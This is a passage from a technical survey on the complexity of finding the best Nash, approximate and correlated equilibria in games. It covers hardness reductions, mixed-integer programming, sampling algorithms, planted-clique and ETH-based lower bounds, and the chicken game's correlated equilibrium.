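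Earlier reductions don't give this result. To make every payoff in Gilboa and Zemel's game nonnegative, we have to add $nk^2$ to all of them. With ten employees and a committee of four, the good equilibrium then pays each player about 161, and another equilibrium pays 160. An algorithm that guaranteed 99% of the best welfare could return the worse one, and we would learn nothing about the committee. The first published version of Conitzer and Sandholm's reduction had the same weakness, because its lowest payoff was $2-n$. With 100 variables, adding enough to make every payoff nonnegative gives payoffs of 99 in the good equilibria and 98 in the bad one.

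These results require an exact Nash equilibrium but allow its welfare to be below the maximum. A different kind of approximation relaxes the equilibrium condition itself.

### Other questions about a game's equilibria

The same game shows that several related questions are hard. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and there are at least two variables, the equilibrium in which both players choose $f$ is Pareto-dominated by outcomes in which they choose compatible literals. The equilibria that come from satisfying assignments are Pareto-optimal. Deciding whether a two-player game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium is therefore NP-complete. Deciding whether it has more than one equilibrium is also NP-complete, because a second one exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

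Deciding whether any equilibrium uses a given action is also hard. A fast test would let support enumeration skip every support containing an action that no equilibrium uses.

Counting the equilibria is harder still. The class #P contains the problems of counting an instance's solutions, where a proposed solution is easy to check. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is #P-complete. Conitzer and Sandholm's game has one more equilibrium than the formula has satisfying assignments; in the example, two assignments gave three equilibria. So counting the equilibria of a two-player game is #P-hard.

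None of this shows that finding some equilibrium is NP-hard. In each of these games, both players choosing $f$ is an equilibrium, whatever the formula is, and the Lemke-Howson algorithm finds it immediately if $f$ is the label dropped first. This equilibrium gives no information about whether the formula is satisfiable. To prove by a reduction of this kind that finding some equilibrium is NP-hard, we would need games in which every equilibrium lets us determine whether the formula is satisfiable. The previous section explained why such a reduction would imply NP = coNP.

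### Three or more players

For two players, the threshold question is in NP, with the supports as certificates. With three players, neither the supports nor a list of the probabilities, which may be irrational, can serve as a certificate. The right class for this problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$, named after the existential theory of the reals. It contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities, such as $x^2 = 2$ and $x > 0$. It includes NP and lies within PSPACE.

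The threshold question belongs to this class, because we can write the probabilities as unknowns and the equilibrium conditions as polynomial inequalities. Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas proved that it is also complete for the class when there are at least three players. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, give a short proof, which starts from equations such as

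$$x_1y_2 - x_2y_1 = 0, \qquad x_1y_1 - 2x_2y_2 = 0,$$

where $x$ and $y$ must be probability distributions. Up to a rescaling of the payoffs, their game works as follows:

- The first player chooses one of the equations and a sign, plus or minus.
- The second player chooses an index $i$ and the third an index $j$.
- The first player receives the coefficient of $x_iy_j$ in the chosen equation, multiplied by the sign. The other two players each lose that amount.

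The mixed strategies of the second and third players are candidate values for $x$ and $y$. If these values violate an equation, the first player can choose that equation with the right sign and get a positive expected payoff. The first player can also guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by choosing each sign half the time, and so gets at least 0 in every equilibrium. Welfare is the negative of the first player's payoff, so in equilibrium it is never above 0, and it is exactly 0 only when $x$ and $y$ satisfy all the equations. If a solution exists, welfare is 0 in the equilibrium where the other two players use that solution and the first player mixes evenly over all actions. Deciding whether some equilibrium has a welfare of at least 0 is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the equations have a solution.

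In this example, the first equation forces $x = y$, and the second then requires $x_1^2 = 2x_2^2$. The only solution is $x_1 = 2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.586. The best equilibrium therefore uses irrational probabilities, although every payoff is a whole number.

Even when an equilibrium with rational probabilities exists, writing it down may take exponentially many digits. Berthelsen and Hansen point out that an earlier paper overlooked this and claimed NP-completeness for deciding whether a game has an equilibrium from which no group of players could deviate to the benefit of all its members. With three or more players, the correct class is $\exists\mathbb{R}$.

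Restricting the payoffs does not always make the problem easier. Berthelsen and Hansen proved that deciding whether a three-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that gives every player at least 0 is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a compendium of $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete problems, also lists the problem of deciding whether some equilibrium gives every player at least a given payoff in symmetric games where every payoff is 0 or 1.

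### Coordination on a network

The games in these proofs are artificial, but the best-equilibrium problem is also hard in a simple model of people who want to make the same choice as their friends. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues studied this problem on networks in *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games* (2023). Each player chooses one language, P or Q, to use with all their friends. Suppose A-players get 3/4 for each friend they match on P and 1/4 for each friend they match on Q, while B-players get 1/4 for P and 3/4 for Q. Neither type gets anything for a mismatch.

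Here is a small example. Three A-players are all friends with one another, and so are three B-players. A seventh player, of type B, is friends with two of the A-players and one of the B-players. These are the most important outcomes:

| A-group | B-group | Seventh player | Seventh player's payoff | Welfare | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | P | 1/2 | 11 | No |
| P | Q | Q | 3/4 | 10.5 | Yes |
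| Q | Q | Q | 9/4 | 9.5 | Yes |
| P | P | P | 3/4 | 8.5 | Yes |

Welfare is highest when the seventh player chooses P, because this benefits two A-players. But the seventh player gets more from a single match on Q than from two matches on P, so that player would switch to Q.

Finding some equilibrium of such a game is trivial, because everyone can choose the same language. Finding the outcome with the highest welfare is also easy. The welfare from each friendship equals the sum of two bonuses, each depending only on one friend's choice, minus 1 if the friends choose differently. For two A-players, the bonus is 3/4 for P and 1/4 for Q, so a match on P is worth 3/2, a match on Q is worth 1/2 and a mismatch is worth 3/4 + 1/4 − 1 = 0. Maximising welfare means dividing the players into two groups so that the total loss from missed bonuses and mismatches is as small as possible. This is the minimum-cut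 problem, which has fast algorithms.

The equilibrium with the highest welfare is much harder to find. Deligkas and colleagues studied this problem for pure equilibria. The two types get payoffs $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ for a match on language P, and $1 - \gamma_A$ and $1 - \gamma_B$ for a match on language Q. The problem is easy if both types prefer the same language, or if each type gets nothing from the other type's favourite. Otherwise, it is NP-hard.

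The proof starts from the hitting-set problem, in which we are given a collection of three-element sets and must choose as few elements as possible so that every set contains at least one of them. The network has a player for each element and a player for each set, all of type B. It also has two large blocks of players, one choosing P and the other choosing Q in any best equilibrium. The links to these blocks are balanced so that a set-player is willing to choose P only if at least one of its three element-players does. The numbers are also chosen so that welfare is highest when every set-player chooses P and as few element-players as possible do. In the best equilibrium, the element-players who choose P therefore correspond to a smallest hitting set. Without the equilibrium condition, we could assign P to the set-players directly, whatever the element-players chose.

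Minimum cuts also find the equilibrium of these games that maximises the potential, a function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. One potential for the stag hunt is 1 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. Maximising the potential therefore selects the hare equilibrium, which has the lowest welfare.

If players want to differ from their friends instead, maximising welfare is NP-hard even without the equilibrium condition. The companion paper *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) gives this comparison of the two settings:

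| Task | Players want to match | Players want to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Best equilibrium | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Highest potential | polynomial time | NP-hard |

The paper notes that the language game is simple enough to have been used at university open days to introduce school pupils to game theory. Players can therefore understand a game completely and still be unable to find its best equilibrium in a reasonable time, so that equilibrium is a less plausible prediction of what they will do.

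### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving one is NP-hard in general, but commercial solvers have improved over decades and can handle many large instances. Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer (2005) used such programs in *Mixed-integer programming methods for finding Nash equilibria* to search over the supports of the players' strategies in a two-player game.

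In one formulation, each action has a variable for its regret, the amount by which its payoff falls short of the player's best available payoff. In equilibrium, every action has either zero probability or zero regret. A variable that must be 0 or 1 decides which. Let $r_i$ and $s_j$ be the regrets of row $i$ and column $j$, let $b_i$ and $c_j$ be these 0-1 variables, and let $M$ be at least as large as the difference between any two payoffs of the same player. The program is to maximise $u + v$ subject to

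$$\sum_j R_{ij}y_j + r_i = u, \qquad x_i \le 1 - b_i, \qquad 0 \le r_i \le Mb_i \qquad \text{for every row } i,$$

$$\sum_i C_{ij}x_i + s_j = v, \qquad y_j \le 1 - c_j, \qquad 0 \le s_j \le Mc_j \qquad \text{for every column } j,$$

with $x$ and $y$ probability distributions. If $b_i = 1$, row $i$ has probability zero and may have positive regret. If $b_i = 0$, the row player may use row $i$, but its regret must be zero. The feasible solutions are exactly the equilibria, and $u + v$ is their welfare. To maximise one player's payoff instead, we only have to change the objective.

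Solvers usually begin by letting the 0-1 variables take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, whose optimum is an upper bound on the welfare of every equilibrium. They then fix one variable at 0 or 1, solve the linear program for each case, and repeat this with the remaining variables. They can discard a case once its bound is no higher than the welfare of an equilibrium they have already found.

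In the prisoner's dilemma version of the stag hunt, where hunting hare against a stag hunter pays 5, we can take $M = 5$. The calculation goes as follows:

1. With all the variables free, the bound is 28/3. This is more than any cell of the table is worth, so it tells us little.
2. Fix the row player's variable for stag. At 0, stag would have to be a best response, which is impossible because hare always pays more. At 1, the row player always hunts hare, and the bound falls to 6.4.
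3. Fix the column player's variable for stag. The value 0 is again impossible, and at 1 both players hunt hare. The bound is now 4, the welfare of the only equilibrium.

In the original stag hunt, with $M = 4$, the first bound is 8 and the stag equilibrium reaches it, so the solver can stop without examining the other two equilibria. In the worst case, however, the number of cases it has to examine may grow exponentially with the number of actions.

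How well mixed-integer programming works depends on the task. Sandholm and colleagues compared it with Lemke-Howson and with a support-enumeration method that tries small supports first. When the task was to find a single equilibrium in games whose equilibria all have medium-sized supports, mixed-integer programming was drastically faster than support enumeration but did not beat Lemke-Howson. The other two methods can also look for the best equilibrium by searching for all equilibria, but Sandholm and colleagues found that this was orders of magnitude slower than mixed-integer programming.

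With three or more players, the constraints contain products of probabilities. Some current solvers accept such products, and recent formulations use these solvers to find an equilibrium in small multiplayer games.

A related approach searches for the best pure equilibrium when each player has too many actions to list. Dragotto and Scatamacchia (2021), in *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm*, apply it to games in which each player solves an integer program, such as choosing which projects to fund within a budget. The algorithm first finds the outcome with the highest welfare, ignoring incentives. If some player would gain by switching to another action, it adds the constraint that this player's payoff must be at least what that action would give, and then optimises again. Every equilibrium satisfies all these constraints, so the first outcome from which no player would gain by switching is the best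 pure equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the algorithm starts with both players hunting stag, for a welfare of 8. The row player would switch to hare, so the algorithm adds a constraint that rules out every outcome in which the row player hunts stag. In the best remaining outcome, only the column player hunts stag, and the welfare is 5. The column player would also switch, so the algorithm adds another constraint, which leaves only the equilibrium, with a welfare of 4.

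A solver may run out of time before it proves that an equilibrium has the highest welfare, or before it finds any equilibrium. With some of Sandholm and colleagues' formulations, a solver that is stopped early still returns strategies and a proven limit on how much a player could gain by deviating.

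## Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A player who could gain only a tiny amount by deviating may not bother, so an outcome that is almost an equilibrium can be good enough. An ε-approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Because the size of ε means little without a fixed payoff scale, researchers shift and rescale each game so that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, which leaves the exact equilibria unchanged.

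The prisoner's dilemma version of the stag hunt has payoffs from 0 to 5, so we divide them by 5 to scale them to between 0 and 1. If both players hunt stag, each gets 0.8 and could get 1 by switching to hare. Both hunting stag is therefore a 0.2-equilibrium, with welfare 1.6. The only exact equilibrium, in which both hunt hare, has welfare 0.8. An approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one and have much higher welfare.

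Finding an exact equilibrium that achieves a fixed fraction of the best welfare is still NP-hard. The alternative is to look for an ε-equilibrium with nearly the welfare of the best exact equilibrium.

Conitzer and Sandholm's reduction does not show that the approximate version is hard. Suppose both players mix evenly over the $n$ literals of an assignment that violates a clause. Each could switch to that clause and get $n$ instead of $n-1$, a gain of only $1/n$ after dividing the payoffs by $n$. With 100 variables, every assignment gives a 0.01-equilibrium in which each player gets 0.99, whether or not it satisfies the formula.

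### Searching through small samples

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved that every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions. If each player has $N$ actions, the number needed is proportional to $\log N/\varepsilon^2$.

To see why, take any exact equilibrium $(x, y)$, with payoffs $u$ and $v$. Draw $k$ actions at random from $x$ and $k$ from $y$. Let $x'$ and $y'$ be the mixed strategies that play each action as often as it came up in the draws.

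1. The payoff of a given row against $y'$ is the average of $k$ independent draws between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the row's payoff against $y$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2k/2}$.
2. There are $N$ rows and $N$ columns, so the probability that any of these payoffs is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $4Ne^{-\varepsilon^2k/2}$. This is below 1 when $k > 2\ln(4N)/\varepsilon^2$, so at least one sample keeps all of them within $\varepsilon/2$.
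3. In such a sample, the row player uses only rows that were best responses to $y$. Each of them paid $u$ before and pays at least $u - \varepsilon/2$ now. No row paid more than $u$ before, so none pays more than $u + \varepsilon/2$ now. The row player can therefore gain at most ε, and the same holds for the column player.

Each player's payoff also stays within $\varepsilon/2$ of its old value, so the welfare changes by at most ε.

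For example, a game with a million actions per player has a 0.1-equilibrium in which each player uses at most 3,041 of them. With a hundred actions per player, the formula gives 1,199 draws, which is more than the number of actions, so the bound is not useful.

The theorem gives a simple algorithm that tests every pair of samples. Each player has at most $N^k$ samples, so the search takes time $N^{O(\log N/\varepsilon^2)}$. For fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only as a power of $\log N$. When $N = 1{,}000$, the polynomial $N^3$ is $10^9$, $N^{\log_2 N}$ is about $10^{30}$ and $2^N$ is about $10^{301}$.

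The proof works for any exact equilibrium, including the one with the highest welfare. A search that tests all the pairs and keeps the best ε-equilibrium therefore finds one whose welfare is at most ε below that of the best exact equilibrium. A search for any ε-equilibrium can stop at the first one it finds, but its worst-case time bound is the same.

This search also makes NP-hardness very unlikely for a fixed ε. If the approximate best-equilibrium problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. Evidence that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm must therefore rest on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

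### Polynomial-time algorithms

Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou found a very short algorithm for a 1/2-equilibrium. It starts with any row $i$, finds the column player's best response $j$, and then finds the row player's best response $k$ to $j$. The column player plays $j$, and the row player plays $i$ and $k$ with probability 1/2 each. The row player loses nothing by playing $k$ and at most 1 by playing $i$, so their average loss is at most 1/2. The same bound applies to the column player, because $j$ is a best response to $i$, which the row player plays half of the time.

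In von Stengel's example from the section on finding some equilibrium, suppose we start with Bottom. The column player's best response is Left, and the row player's best response to Left is Top. The row player mixes Top and Bottom evenly and gets 1.5, but could get 3 by playing only Top. That gain of 1.5 is a quarter of the game's highest payoff, 6, so the result is a 0.25-equilibrium.

An algorithm with a better guarantee has to use more actions. For any error below 1/2, there are games in which every approximate equilibrium needs a number of actions that grows with $\log N$. Later algorithms therefore use linear programming to find strategies with large supports. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, list the successive records:

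| Algorithm | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis | 0.75 |
| Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou | 0.5, later 0.382 |
| Bosse, Byrka and Markakis | 0.364 |
| Tsaknakis and Spirakis | 0.3393 |
| Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis | 0.3333 |
| Li and Li | 0.30954 |

The last three algorithms, and the one with 0.382, can exceed these figures by an arbitrarily small amount.

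Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis defined the error of a pair of strategies as the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating. Their method reduces this error in small steps, using a linear program to find the best direction for each one. It may reach a pair whose error is still above zero but which no small step improves. The dual of the last linear program then gives two more strategies, and a suitable combination of these with the pair already found has an error of at most about 0.3393.

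This record stood for fifteen years. The analyses of the 0.3393 and 1/3 algorithms are tight, so improving on them required a new way to combine the strategies. Li and Li found one in October 2026 with OpenAI's Codex, which proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. To bound the error, they treat the payoffs at the few strategies the algorithm computes as unknowns that must satisfy certain inequalities. For instance, a best response must give at least as high a payoff as any alternative. The largest error consistent with these inequalities bounds the algorithm's error in games of every size.

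### Lower bounds for finding some approximate equilibrium

Polynomial-time algorithms probably can't reach every positive error. Aviad Rubinstein's 2016 proof assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that the end-of-the-line problem takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is the length of the description of its two circuits. The tilde means the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a factor polynomial in $\log n$. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant error $\gamma_0 > 0$ that no algorithm can reach in time $N^{O((\log N)^{1-c})}$, for any $c > 0$. The sampling search is therefore close to the best possible for errors up to $\gamma_0$. But $\gamma_0$ is very small, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for errors between $\gamma_0$ and 0.30954.

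Later work also uses a statement called PCP-for-PPAD, named after the PCP theorem for NP. That theorem implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. PCP-for-PPAD concerns games with many players, each of whom has two actions and interacts with at most three others. It states that finding an approximate equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard even if we ignore a small fixed fraction of the players. OpenAI proved this conjecture in September 2026. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the proof covers the conjecture's original form, which requires a quasilinear reduction, meaning one that barely increases the size of the problem. Combined with PPAD-ETH, this means that finding such an equilibrium in a game with $m$ players takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$.

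Birthday repetition turns such a game into a two-player game. Suppose the original game has two sides of $m$ players each, and players interact only with those on the other side. Each new player chooses a block of $k$ original players from their side and an action for every member of the block. Two random blocks have about $k^2/m$ interactions between them, so each block needs about $\sqrt m$ members for there to be one interaction on average. Each new player then has about $2^{\sqrt m}$ actions, up to smaller factors in the exponent. If $N = 2^{\sqrt m}$, a running time of $2^m$ is $N^{\log_2 N}$.

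Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, studied the case where the permitted error shrinks as the game grows. With equal blocks, birthday repetition rules out only running times up to about $N^{(\log N)/\varepsilon}$, while the sampling search takes $N^{O((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)}$. Golowich closed the gap by using blocks of unequal size. With 10,000 original players on each side, two blocks of 10 members have on average only about 0.01 interactions between them, so the payoffs carry little information. Enlarging one of the blocks to 1,000 members raises the average to about one interaction.

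A player with a block of 1,000 would normally need $2^{1000}$ actions to cover every combination. Golowich allows only a small fraction of these, but mixtures of them can still represent every combination in a weakened form. This reduces the effect of an interaction to about 0.1, ignoring constant factors, which is still ten times the effect with equal blocks. If PPAD-ETH and PCP-for-PPAD hold, no algorithm can then run in time $N^{((\log N)/\varepsilon^2)^{1-c}}$ for any $c > 0$, as long as ε shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt N$.

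With more players, larger errors also become hard to achieve. For a fixed number of players $k$, a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an error of $1 - 1/k$. Better algorithms exist, but the known guarantees also approach 1 as $k$ grows, and an error of 1 guarantees nothing because no player can gain more than that. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves under PPAD-ETH that, for any fixed error below 1, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve it.

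The construction turns a hard two-player game into one with many more players. Each new player submits a list of outcomes of the original game, one for each of $t$ rounds. In each round, a rule scores the submitted outcomes by how well their actions do against the mixture of all submissions, then reduces the weight of lists with low scores until a fixed fraction $q$ of the total weight is left. A player gets 1 if their list keeps its full weight in every round and 0 otherwise, so the average payoff is at most $q^t$, which is close to zero when $t$ is large.

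If nearly all the submitted outcomes in some round score close to the highest, the mixture gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Otherwise, a list of the highest-scoring outcomes would almost certainly survive, so every player could gain nearly 1 by submitting it. Any strategies with an error of at most ε therefore yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game. The number of players needed depends on ε but not on the size of the original game.

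### The best approximate equilibrium and planted cliques

When we also want high welfare, the problem is already hard at a larger error, even with two players. The evidence comes from the planted clique problem, which starts with a random graph. The graph has $n$ vertices, and a coin toss for each pair decides whether to draw a line between them. A clique is a set of vertices with a line between every two, and the largest one usually has about $2\log_2 n$ vertices. We then choose $k$ vertices at random and draw all the missing lines between them. The problem is to find these $k$ vertices.

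If $k$ is somewhat larger than $2\log_2 n$, we can find the clique by trying all small sets of vertices, which takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$. The known polynomial-time algorithms need a much larger clique, of size proportional to $\sqrt n$. In a graph with a million vertices, $2\log_2 n$ is about 40 and $\sqrt n$ is 1,000.

Hazan and Krauthgamer (2011), in *How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?*, proved that for some small constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium with nearly the best welfare is at least as hard as finding a planted clique of size $C\ln n$, where $C$ is a constant. Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč extended the reduction in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*. In their version, each player chooses either a vertex or one of many additional actions, which we can call challenges:

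- If both choose vertices, each gets $\alpha$ if the vertices are the same or have a line between them, and 0 otherwise.
- If one chooses a vertex and the other a challenge, the challenger gets 1 or 0 according to a random table, in which each entry is 1 with probability $\beta < \alpha$. The other player gets 0.
- If both choose challenges, each gets a smaller amount $\gamma$.

If both players mix evenly over the planted clique, each gets $\alpha$. A challenge yields only about $\beta$ on average against the clique, and no other vertex yields more than $\alpha$, so this pair of strategies is almost certainly an exact equilibrium.

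Conversely, take an ε-equilibrium with nearly this welfare. If $\alpha$ is slightly above 1/2, the players must nearly always choose vertices, because every other combination gives them at most 1/2 on average. Their two vertices must also nearly always match or have a line between them. The players can't achieve this with only a few vertices, because there are enough challenges that, for every set of fewer than some constant times $\ln n$ vertices, at least one has payoff 1 against every vertex in the set. If a player chose from such a set with probability $p$, the opponent could get $p$ by using that challenge, so $p$ can't be much larger than $\alpha + \varepsilon$.

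When $\alpha + \varepsilon$ is below 1, each player must use many vertices. An algorithm can then use the two strategies to find two sets of vertices with edges joining at least 5/9 of the pairs between them. In a random graph, edges would join only about half of the pairs between sets of this size, and the algorithm can use the excess to find the planted clique. Since $\alpha$ can be as close to 1/2 as we like, the argument works for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/2.

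The problem becomes easy at an error of exactly 1/2. Austrin and colleagues proved that some 1/2-equilibrium in which one player uses a single action has at least as much welfare as the best exact equilibrium. Let $(x, y)$ be the best exact equilibrium, and suppose the row player gets at least as much as the column player. Some column that $y$ uses gives the row player at least their equilibrium payoff against $x$. Let the column player always choose this column, which is still a best response to $x$. If the row player can now gain more than 1/2 by deviating, let them mix $x$ evenly with a best response. The column player may lose up to half their payoff, but the row player gains at least as much as the column player loses.

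Once one player's action is fixed, the welfare and the limits on deviations are linear in the other player's probabilities, so solving one linear program for each row and each column and keeping the best result is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, this method returns "both hunt stag", which has twice the welfare of the exact equilibrium.

The two tasks therefore become easy at different errors:

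| Permitted error | Some approximate equilibrium | One with nearly the best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $\gamma_0$ | Not polynomial under PPAD-ETH | Not polynomial under PPAD-ETH |
| Between $\gamma_0$ and 0.30954 | Open | As hard as planted clique |
| Between 0.30954 and 1/2 | Polynomial time | As hard as planted clique |
| 1/2 or more | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Accepting lower welfare makes the problem easier only if the permitted error is large enough. Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm finds ε-equilibria, then for any error larger than ε, another polynomial-time algorithm finds approximate equilibria with at least a fixed fraction of the best welfare. Together with Li and Li's algorithm, this gives such a guarantee for every error above 0.30954. For a much smaller error, Austrin and colleagues proved that in games where an exact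 equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 0.9, finding a 0.00027-equilibrium with an average payoff of even 0.1 is as hard as finding a planted clique.

Other problems about approximate equilibria are equally hard. One is deciding whether a game has two approximate equilibria that differ substantially. (Every game has infinitely many that differ slightly.) Another is finding an approximate equilibrium with an error below 1/2 in which the players use at most $(\ln n)/2$ actions.

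The planted clique conjecture, which states that no polynomial-time algorithm finds planted cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$, has not been refuted. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) improves the trade-off between running time and clique size, but only for cliques of size proportional to $\sqrt n$. It also lists several broad families of algorithms that provably fail on smaller cliques. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) constructs a public-key encryption scheme based on a stronger form of the conjecture and a second assumption.

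### From formulas to approximate equilibria

The planted clique conjecture is about random graphs. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein based a similar result on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns the hardest formulas. Their proof uses a free game, in which a referee sends each of two partners an independent random question. The partners can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk during the game, and both win if their answers pass a test.

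Scott Aaronson, Russell Impagliazzo and Dana Moshkovitz showed how to turn a formula into a free game by birthday repetition. For a formula with $n$ variables and a similar number of clauses, the referee asks one partner about roughly $\sqrt n$ clauses and the other about roughly $\sqrt n$ variables. The first partner must give values that satisfy the clauses, and the second must give values for the variables. The referee checks that the two agree on any variable that appears in both questions. If the formula has 10,000 variables, a question with 100 three-variable clauses and a question with 100 variables share about three variables on average.

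If the formula is satisfiable, the partners can always win by using a satisfying assignment. If it isn't, the reduction must make them fail with at least a fixed probability. It therefore starts by applying the PCP theorem, which turns an unsatisfiable formula into one where every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

An ordinary two-player game has no referee, so each player must choose both a question and an answer. A zero-sum side game keeps them from choosing only easy questions, because the opponent can profit from any question a player chooses too often. In an approximate equilibrium with high welfare, the players must choose questions almost evenly and answer them well.

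The resulting game has $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions per player, up to smaller factors in the exponent. An algorithm much faster than $N^{\log N}$ would therefore solve satisfiability in much less than $2^n$ steps, which ETH rules out.

Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani point out in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* that the result of Braverman, Ko and Weinstein applies only to small errors. That result appears to cover errors as large as 0.8, but the game it uses has very large payoffs, and scaling them to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks the error too. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani designed a side game with payoffs between −4 and 4, so their result holds for every error below 1/8. Under ETH, finding an approximate equilibrium with such an error and nearly the best welfare takes time $N^{\tilde\Omega(\log N)}$.

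They then derived the same bound for several yes-or-no questions. For every ε below 1/8, it takes this long to decide whether a game has an ε-equilibrium that:

- gives each player at least a certain payoff
- gives one player, or both together, at most a certain payoff
- restricts one player to a given set of actions
- never has the row player choose any one action with more than a certain probability.

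The sampling search can be adapted to such constraints, so these questions also have quasi-polynomial algorithms.

### After the refutation of ETH

For formulas with $n$ variables and a fixed number of literals per clause, the algorithms with which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026 take time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. If we take logarithms to base 2 and set the hidden constant to 1, it stays above $n/2$ until $n$ reaches $2^{256}$.

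*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It states that for every $c > 0$, no algorithm solves satisfiability in time $O(2^{L^{1-c}})$ on formulas of length $L$. The new algorithms are consistent with the hypothesis, because $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^{1-c}$ for every fixed $c > 0$.

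Brunner and colleagues also prove a general theorem for converting lower bounds that relied on ETH. Approximate equilibria are not among their examples, but we can derive the bound in the same way. Let $s$ be the number of variables and clauses in a formula. The reduction produces a game with about $2^{\sqrt s}$ actions per player, so $\log_2 N$ is about $\sqrt s$. Suppose an algorithm could find an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best welfare in time

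$$N^{(\log_2 N)^{1-c}} = 2^{(\log_2 N)^{2-c}}.$$

The algorithm would then solve satisfiability in time of about $2^{s^{1-c/2}}$. For $c = 0.2$, this is $2^{s^{0.9}}$, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. We left smaller factors out of the size of the game, but we can absorb them by changing $c$ slightly. So, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm solves this problem in time $N^{(\log N)^{1-c}}$ for any $c > 0$.

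This bound is only slightly weaker than the one under ETH, and it still rules out polynomial time. Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani had also obtained a slightly better running-time bound than Braverman, Ko and Weinstein. That difference disappears under the new hypothesis, but their result still covers much larger errors.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis could also be false. If satisfiability actually took time about $2^{s^a}$ for some $a$ below 1, the same calculation would give a bound of about $2^{(\log N)^{2a}}$ for the game. This is more than polynomial if $a$ is above 1/2, but at $a = 1/2$ the reduction would give no useful bound, because writing down the game would take as long as solving the formula.

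The refutation of ETH does not refute PPAD-ETH. We can write an end-of-the-line problem as a formula of about the same length as its circuits, so the new algorithms solve it in time $2^{o(n)}$, but Deng and colleagues point out that PPAD-ETH, as originally stated, already allows the exponent to be smaller by this much. By the same translation, a much faster algorithm for satisfiability would refute PPAD-ETH, so PPAD-ETH implies the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The converse may be false, because end-of-the-line could be much easier than satisfiability. In that case, some approximate equilibrium might be easy to find for every fixed error, while finding one with nearly the best welfare would still take more than polynomial time.

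## Finding the best correlated equilibrium

An approximate equilibrium lets players pass up small gains. Another way to make the problem easier is to keep the rule that nobody gains by deviating, but to let the players coordinate instead of choosing independently. In the game of chicken, two drivers approach a crossing from different streets, and each must stop or go:

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
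| **Stop** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops, and welfare is 9. In the third, each driver stops with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, so expected welfare is 28/3, or about 9.33.

Now suppose a mediator picks an outcome at random and privately tells each driver what to do. It tells both to stop with probability 1/2, only the row driver to stop with probability 1/4, and only the column driver to stop with probability 1/4. A driver told to go knows that the other was told to stop, so the driver gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by stopping. A driver told to stop believes that the other was also told to stop with probability 2/3. Obeying then gives an average of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and going would give the same average, 7 × 2/3. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and expected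 welfare is 10.5, more than in any Nash equilibrium.

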